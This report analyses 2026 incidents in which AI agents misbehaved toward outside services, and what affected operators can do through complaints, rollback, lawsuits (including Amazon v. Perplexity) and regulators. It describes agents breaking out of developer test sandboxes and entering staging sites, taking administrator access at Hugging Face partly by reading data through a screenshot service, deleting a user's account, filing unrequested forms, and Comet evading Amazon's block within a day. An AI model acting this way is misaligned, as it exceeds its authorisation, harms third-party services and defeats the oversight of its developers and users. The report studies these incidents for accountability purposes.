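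Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, reached a less reassuring conclusion after 48 hours working with public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found that agents had got into staging environments, which are test copies of websites that owners rarely intend the public to see. The agents had also looked for exposed configuration files and opened accounts with disposable email addresses. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric Security counted 55 targeted sites between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data site, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Mayo Clinic.

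Most of the data was public, so the 55 targeted sites shouldn't be counted as 55 break-ins. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks". No outside expert had confirmed Asymmetric's findings when Smalley wrote about them, and she notes that the company gave little detail on how it reached them.

Transluce and Asymmetric don't necessarily disagree about sensitive data, because Transluce reported what it found in two sets of records, while Asymmetric asked what those records could rule out. A scanning service's record covers only the requests that passed through it. If an agent later reached the site another way, the evidence may exist only in the site's own log and the developer's transcript. Majid and colleagues add that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible. One of Asymmetric's founders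 thought the agents might have been trying to hide what they did, but someone who registers an account with a disposable inbox also loses the emails, even without intending to hide anything.

Even when a company reviews its own logs, finding no bulk extraction doesn't prove that nothing left the system, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The 55 sites could compare Asymmetric's findings with any records they still had. A site that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had none left from March when Asymmetric published on 1 October.

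Public records show that an agent visited a site more reliably than they show what it took. A service's staff can easily miss such visits. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, describes scans over three months, an average of about one every eight minutes. If they were spread evenly, they would never have triggered an ordinary rate limit.

### What a complaint must contain

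Suppose a city permit office notices that an agent is filing one application a minute. The office can block the agent, but only the developer can stop it from moving on to the next city. To do that, the developer has to find that agent's run among thousands, and a message like "your AI is spamming us" won't help much.

Suppose 1,000 of the developer's runs share one network address and each sends a request every ten seconds, for a total of 100 requests a second. If the office gives the time only to the minute, its complaint matches 6,000 requests. Giving the time to the second narrows this to 100, and adding the name of the website probably narrows it to one. The office should also state how accurate its clock is, because an error of five seconds would send the developer to a different 100 requests.

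| What to include | Example | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time and time zone | 5 December 2026, 12:09:03.4 UTC | Finds the requests it sent at that moment |
| Sender's address and port | 203.0.113.7, port 51544 | Separates runs that share an address |
| Method and page | POST to the street-closure form | Confirms that it has the right request |
| Signing key and nonce, if there are any | The key's identifier and the single-use value | Looks up the one request it signed with that value |
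| What the agent entered | "Mill Street, 12 June" | Searches its transcripts for the same text |
| Reference number in the office's reply | SC-48213 | Searches for the number in the result the agent received |
| What is happening now | "Still filing one form a minute" | Decides whether to pause the run at once |
| A person to call | A clerk's direct number | Checks facts and reports back |

The port is a number that distinguishes connections from the same address. Many services don't log it, but without it, the log may not show which of the clients sharing an address sent a request. A signature identifies a single request only if the developer keeps a record of which run used which nonce.

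The reference number is the easiest item to add. The office puts a different number in each reply, and the harness passes the reply to the model, so the number ends up in the transcript, where the developer can search for it. This works even when the agent runs on a customer's computer and the developer never sees the network address. It fails if the harness shortens the reply before passing it on, or if the developer doesn't keep transcripts or can't search them.

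It is harder to get a complaint to an agent's developer when the agent went through another company's service. In one part of the Hugging Face attack, an agent had a website-screenshot service open a specially built page. The page requested data from Hugging Face and displayed it, and the agent then read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face would have received that request from the screenshot company, so it would have had to complain to that company first. The screenshot company would then have had to identify the customer responsible before anyone could reach OpenAI.

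All this has to happen quickly. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The developer needs someone on call too, and may have to stop more than the run that the service complained about. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and halting one would have left the others working.

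### Where a service can send it

There is no standard way for a service to tell a developer that its agent is misbehaving right now. A service can look up who owns a network address and write to the owner's abuse contact, but the owner is often a cloud company that rents the computer to someone else. Many AI companies have an address for security reports, but the staff who read them mainly expect reports of flaws in the company's own products. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to find an email from OpenAI in a general inbox, and a service that writes to a developer could easily wait as long.

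Services sometimes complain to an agent's developer. The operator of a link shortener, for example, contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of its service. But other operators may not know whom to contact, as this one did. A small step would be to add an urgent complaint address to the public file that some engineers have proposed for agents that sign their requests. A service that checks the signature would then find the address in the same place.

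Chan and colleagues proposed a broader system in which both people and agents could report incidents. It would need ways to collect details, filter out worthless reports, and analyse and respond to large numbers of reports. Agents might report what other agents do, since they would be present at many interactions that no person sees. Reports from services would also cover agents that people run on their own hardware, for which no developer has a transcript.

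In 2025, existing schemes fell well short of this. Some AI companies paid for reports of flaws, OpenAI let users flag custom chatbots, and a few civil society groups collected incidents. Chan and colleagues found nothing that committed companies or governments to respond to those groups' reports. They suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to make companies less afraid of admitting mistakes. That would help the industry learn from incidents, but it could do so without ever stopping an agent mid-run, and the permit office needs someone to answer within minutes.

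A fast channel would also attract false complaints. A competitor could try to halt a company's agents by reporting harm that never happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. The developer can protect itself fairly well by requiring the office to prove that it controls the website, acting only on requests to that website, and comparing the complaint with the transcript. It can also pause the run while it checks, so that a false complaint delays the customer's task by a few minutes instead of ending it.

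Services may not want to rely entirely on the developer's goodwill. Reuters' sources, quoted by Willison, said that attempts to widen an internal investigation at OpenAI had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. A service can send a copy of its complaint to a national cybersecurity agency to create a dated record that the developer doesn't control, though this won't stop the agent any sooner.

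### Who pays for a rollback

Chan and colleagues also propose rollback infrastructure, which would include tools for reversing an agent's action and a standard way to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. The permit office could put a link in its confirmation email that lets the firm cancel an application within a week. This would work without a complaint or the developer's help, but only if someone at the firm reads the email.

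Two parties could also agree in advance on a rollback. Chan and colleagues give the example of a trade between two users' agents that an independent monitor would reverse if it found that one agent had tricked the other into misbehaving. Such arrangements suit payments, because both sides can return what they received, but are little use when one agent has told the other a secret.

Businesses have reason to resist reversals, since a shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments sometimes overrule that objection, as US law does by letting cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. Somebody also has to check each reversal request, or a dishonest customer could blame an agent for a purchase the customer regrets.

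The more serious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If services reliably clean up after agents, developers have less reason to build good monitors and users have less reason to watch what their agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with the user paying a premium or a share of the cost. At the permit office, a cancellation fee would make the events firm more careful about what it delegates, but the firm had asked only for a price when the agent filed the application. The agent's developer would pay nothing unless the law or its contract with the firm required it to.

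## Legal claims open to the operator of an affected service

Suppose the permit office has cancelled the unwanted application and now wants compensation, or wants to keep the agent away. A court can award damages (money for harm already done) or issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). Neither can stop a request in progress, because the office can't sue until it has found out what happened.

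Injunctions also take time. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. Amazon obtained an injunction four months later, but an appeals court suspended it about a week after that. In an emergency, a US judge can issue a temporary order within days, which might help against agents that keep coming back, as they did to the German wiki. An injunction can also cover data already taken. The order against Perplexity required it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

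Damages for a single form would be tiny. If a clerk spends half an hour cancelling the application, the city has lost perhaps $20, which is less than the cost of one letter from a lawyer. Suing makes sense mainly when the service has lost a lot of money or the agent keeps coming back.

### Who the defendant would be

The office could sue the person who used the agent, the business that deployed it or the developer. In the permit case, the events firm is both user and deployer, and its name is on the form. But it had only asked for a price, and it may be a local business that the city does not want to sue. Companies are also reluctant to pursue their own customers. Jeff Wu, a lawyer, points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who shop with forbidden agents, but that nothing in the court record suggests it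 closed any over the use of Perplexity's agent.

An operator that knows only the agent's network address can still sue. US courts can allow a claim against an unnamed "John Doe" and let the operator subpoena a cloud company for the customer's name. This works only if the cloud company still has its logs.

When an incident happens in a developer's own test, there is no outside user to share the blame, so the defendant is easier to identify than when a customer runs the agent. But it may be harder to prove that anyone at the developer intended what the agent did. A testing partner may also be a defendant, as Irregular might be for the internet connection it left open.

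### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to send a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

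In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied in court that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising. Both may be right, since an agent that hides its identity makes security harder and one that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money.

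Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue, but generally has to show a loss of at least $5,000.

#### The order of 9 March 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that collected Facebook users' data with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. On that reasoning, Perplexity's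 customers could not give it access to Amazon's store over Amazon's objection.

#### The appeal

The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and that Perplexity then enters. Another judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The financial website Stockopedia reported both remarks.

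On 4 August 2026, the court ruled for Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The judges found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, because only the user's browser did. They also considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to gain access. They held that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that sending the Assistant instructions does not by itself amount to access by Perplexity.

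The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that the Assistant could not itself be the one breaking the law: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added that because the CFAA is also a criminal law, courts should resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who had helped Perplexity access Amazon.

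The court rejected the claim under California's law for the same reason, even though that law also covers someone who causes access, which might seem to describe a company that sends an agent instructions.

#### How much the user's computer mattered

Lawyers disagree about what protected Perplexity. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. The digital rights group EFF reads the decision as holding that users operate the tool. The opinion supports both readings, because the court relied both on where the requests came from and on who was using the Assistant.

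A case about an agent that runs on the developer's servers would test which of these matters more. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. OpenAI could still argue that the user is the one shopping, but it could not say that its computers never contact the shop. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a developer's control over its agent could amount to access in another case, so developers may still be able to violate the CFAA through their agents.

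Wu thinks the location of the computer an agent runs on is a poor criterion, since agents are increasingly moving to developers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent was doing. An agent doing its user's task would share the user's right to enter, unless the developer used the session for its own purposes. In the permit case, the form was a clumsy attempt to answer the firm's question, so it would probably still count as part of the firm's task, while an agent in a developer's own test is doing the developer's task.

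Wu concedes that the service can't see the instruction that defines the errand. He expects the evidence to come out in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. So a service would have to sue before learning whether its claim was good.

#### What is still open

The court ruled only on Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes. It also said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The case continues in the lower court.

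On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges understood, the court's 4 August reasoning may no longer fit the facts.

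### Hacking law and developers' own tests

The two facts that helped Perplexity would not help a developer whose agent escaped from a test, because the requests come from computers that the developer or its partner controls, and no customer asked for them. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are unlikely to have violated the CFAA. The law requires intentional access, and no person at either company decided to break in.

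Some people have compared these incidents to the Morris worm, a program that disabled much of the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, under the CFAA. Morris hadn't meant to cause that much damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside a sandbox.

The false tip to Philadelphia police raises the opposite problem, because Anthropic did intend its model to visit live websites, but the tip form was open to anyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a yes-or-no question of access. It held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his department banned that use. Anyone may use a public form, so a CFAA claim by the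 permit office would probably fail too, whatever its website said about AI agents.

### What each claim requires

Many of the services affected in 2026 therefore have little recourse under computer-access law and would have to rely on older kinds of claim. In the table, "trespass to chattels" means interference with someone's movable property, such as a server. The descriptions follow US law, which varies by state.

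| Claim | What the service must prove | What its own records can show | What the developer is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-access law | Intentional entry without authorisation, and usually a $5,000 loss | The entry, the barrier and the cost | What staff intended, and which computers did what |
| Contract | An agreement, a breach and a loss | The terms displayed, the button clicked and the cost | The user's instruction, and what the agent read |
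| Trespass to chattels | Intentional interference with the server, and in most courts harm to it | The traffic, slowdowns and deleted files | Whose agent it was, and what staff intended |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and a recognised kind of harm | The harm | Warnings, sandbox settings, monitoring and transcripts |
| Product liability | A defect that caused injury or property damage | The damage | Test results and safer designs |

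An affected service has most of the evidence about harm but must get most of the evidence about fault from the developer. In the US, it normally has to state a plausible case before it can demand the developer's documents, and published incident reports can help it do that. The service should also write to the developer early and ask it to preserve the relevant transcripts, because US courts can punish a company that lets electronic evidence disappear once it expects a lawsuit.

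### Contract

Suppose an events firm's agent ticks a box marked "I agree" before submitting a form to a permit office whose terms forbid trial applications. The terms probably bind the firm, even though nobody there read them. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract without anyone reviewing its actions. The federal E-Sign Act is similar but requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

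The firm could dispute that condition, since it had asked for a price and never told the agent to agree to anything. The office would answer that the firm chose to use an agent and should bear the consequences of its mistakes. The office has the better argument, because it saw an ordinary application and could not have known that the firm had asked only for a price. But courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, and they may treat a foreseeable mistake differently from something as unusual as a break-in.

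Terms reached only through a link at the bottom of a page are a much weaker basis for a claim. US courts generally require a conspicuous notice and some action that shows agreement. An agent might read small print that a person would miss, but no settled rule treats the user as knowing what the agent read.

Repeated visits strengthen a service's claim that the visitor agreed to its terms of use. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company ran automated searches of a database every day and received the terms with each answer. It argued that it had never agreed to them because they arrived only after the data. A federal appeals court rejected this argument, since the company knew the terms and kept returning.

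Constantin reports that when Amazon blocked the agent Muse, it showed Muse's users a pop-up saying that Amazon's customers had agreed to the conditions the agent was breaking. The Ninth Circuit had noted in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access this way.

These terms bind Amazon's customers, not the developer. A service might sue the developer for interference with contract, which broadly means knowingly causing someone else to break an agreement. Amazon's repeated warnings would help show that Perplexity knew about the terms. A developer whose agent opens an account during the developer's own test is in a weaker position, because it may have accepted the terms itself.

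Ticket brokers used software from a company called RMG to buy scarce tickets, and Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007 on several legal theories. Eric Goldman, a law professor, cites the case in his comments following McCarthy's article and asks whether Amazon might likewise win against Perplexity on different grounds.

The permit office would still recover little money under contract law, because damages normally cover only its loss. The office could write a fixed charge for false applications into its terms, but US courts refuse to enforce a charge that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

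### Trespass to chattels and harm to the server

Courts have disagreed for more than 20 years about whether a claim for trespass to chattels requires harm to the server or only unwanted traffic. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a price-comparison company sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, up to roughly 1.5% of the site's total. eBay's servers handled the load, but the judge still ordered the company to stop, partly because other companies might do the same and together overload the site.

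California's Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent emails criticizing Intel to as many as 35,000 of its workers on six occasions. The court ruled four to three that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time staff spent on the messages did not count as harm to the computers.

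A single permit application clearly fails this test. The German wiki would also struggle to meet it, because 200 posts a day is one five-hundredth of the traffic in the eBay case, and most of the harm was the moderators' lost time. The business that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked has a much stronger case, because the model deleted a user's account and continued until the system stopped responding.

If courts dropped the requirement of harm, website owners could use their property rights to exclude agents that cause no harm. Goldman argues that services need legal backing against hostile traffic, but that they also tend to claim more control than they need, and people could face legal trouble over ordinary visits to websites. Requiring harm is a sensible compromise for pages open to the public, although it leaves the permit office without a claim.

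A service can prove most of a trespass claim from its own logs, so it needs less evidence from the developer than it would for a negligence claim. It still has to show that the interference was intentional, which raises the same difficulty as a CFAA claim when an agent escapes from a test.

### Negligence

A negligence claim avoids the problem of intent because the claimant has to prove only that the defendant was careless. Published accounts of the summer's break-ins already contain much of the evidence of carelessness, such as Anthropic's reliance on one layer of defence and OpenAI's decision in June to continue its evaluation despite a warning. A claimant could argue that a careful company would have stopped the evaluation.

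US evidence rules generally don't let a claimant prove carelessness by pointing to safety measures the defendant adopted after an incident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to adopt them. Hugging Face could therefore use the June warning to show that OpenAI had been careless, but it probably couldn't use OpenAI's new monitoring system.

The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because many US courts don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. A service whose staff spent a month investigating an agent might face the same objection. A claim over deleted files or ruined servers is closer to one for property damage, but courts differ on whether data counts as property.

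A developer can also argue that the service's operator was partly at fault. Anthropic's research model got into one company's system partly by reading passwords from an exposed page. If a court put that company's loss at $100,000 and found it 30% responsible, the law in many states would reduce its award to $70,000.

Carelessness is harder to prove for an ordinary product. The permit office would have to show that the developer should have foreseen unwanted forms and could have prevented them at reasonable cost, or that the firm should have supervised its agent. The office has only one example to use as evidence, while the developer knows how often its agents submit forms without being asked.

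### Product liability

Product liability can make a company pay for damage from a defective product even if the company was careful. Bystanders can usually claim too, so the permit office would not need to have bought the agent. However, US law generally limits these claims to personal injury and damage to property other than the product itself, which excludes a clerk's wasted time.

Courts are also still deciding whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed after a teenager's death. That case involved a user and a grave injury, so it offers limited guidance on a claim by a website owner. An agent in a developer's internal test might not count as a product, because nobody has sold it.

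Many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to show that a safer design was feasible. For an AI model, that might mean showing that different training would have reduced the harmful behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with a retrained copy of Mythos 5 is evidence of this kind, but an affected service could not have run it without the company's model and training data.

#### The EU's new directive excludes businesses

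The EU's revised Product Liability Directive looks promising because it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. To address the imbalance of evidence, it lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the company to disclose what it knows, and the court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The rules apply to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

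Only individual people can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. A resident whose family photos an agent deleted could have a claim. The permit office, Hugging Face and a company that runs a website could not claim for their own losses.

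In the EU, operators of affected services would have to bring claims under national law, where they usually need to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier for businesses as well as individuals, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What regulators can do

Regulators can demand a developer's internal records without first proving a private claim. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The permit office would have to sue before it could obtain such testimony, and might then wait a year or more.

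The FTC can examine a developer's practices as a whole, including incidents the victims never learned about, and can seek an order that changes how the company operates. But its main power covers only unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Exposing a service's private chats fits that test better than putting a false application in a city's database. The FTC might also investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, but that would do little for the city office that received the false application.

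The European Commission has stronger powers over the most capable models. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model's availability in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents.

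The Act's research exemption, which makes the duty to report such incidents uncertain, could also limit these investigations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's reach. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A court may have to decide whether the exemption covers internal testing.

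A fine would go to public funds, so a service that wanted compensation would still have to sue. But if the Commission or the FTC published its findings, the service could use them to make its case plausible enough to reach discovery.
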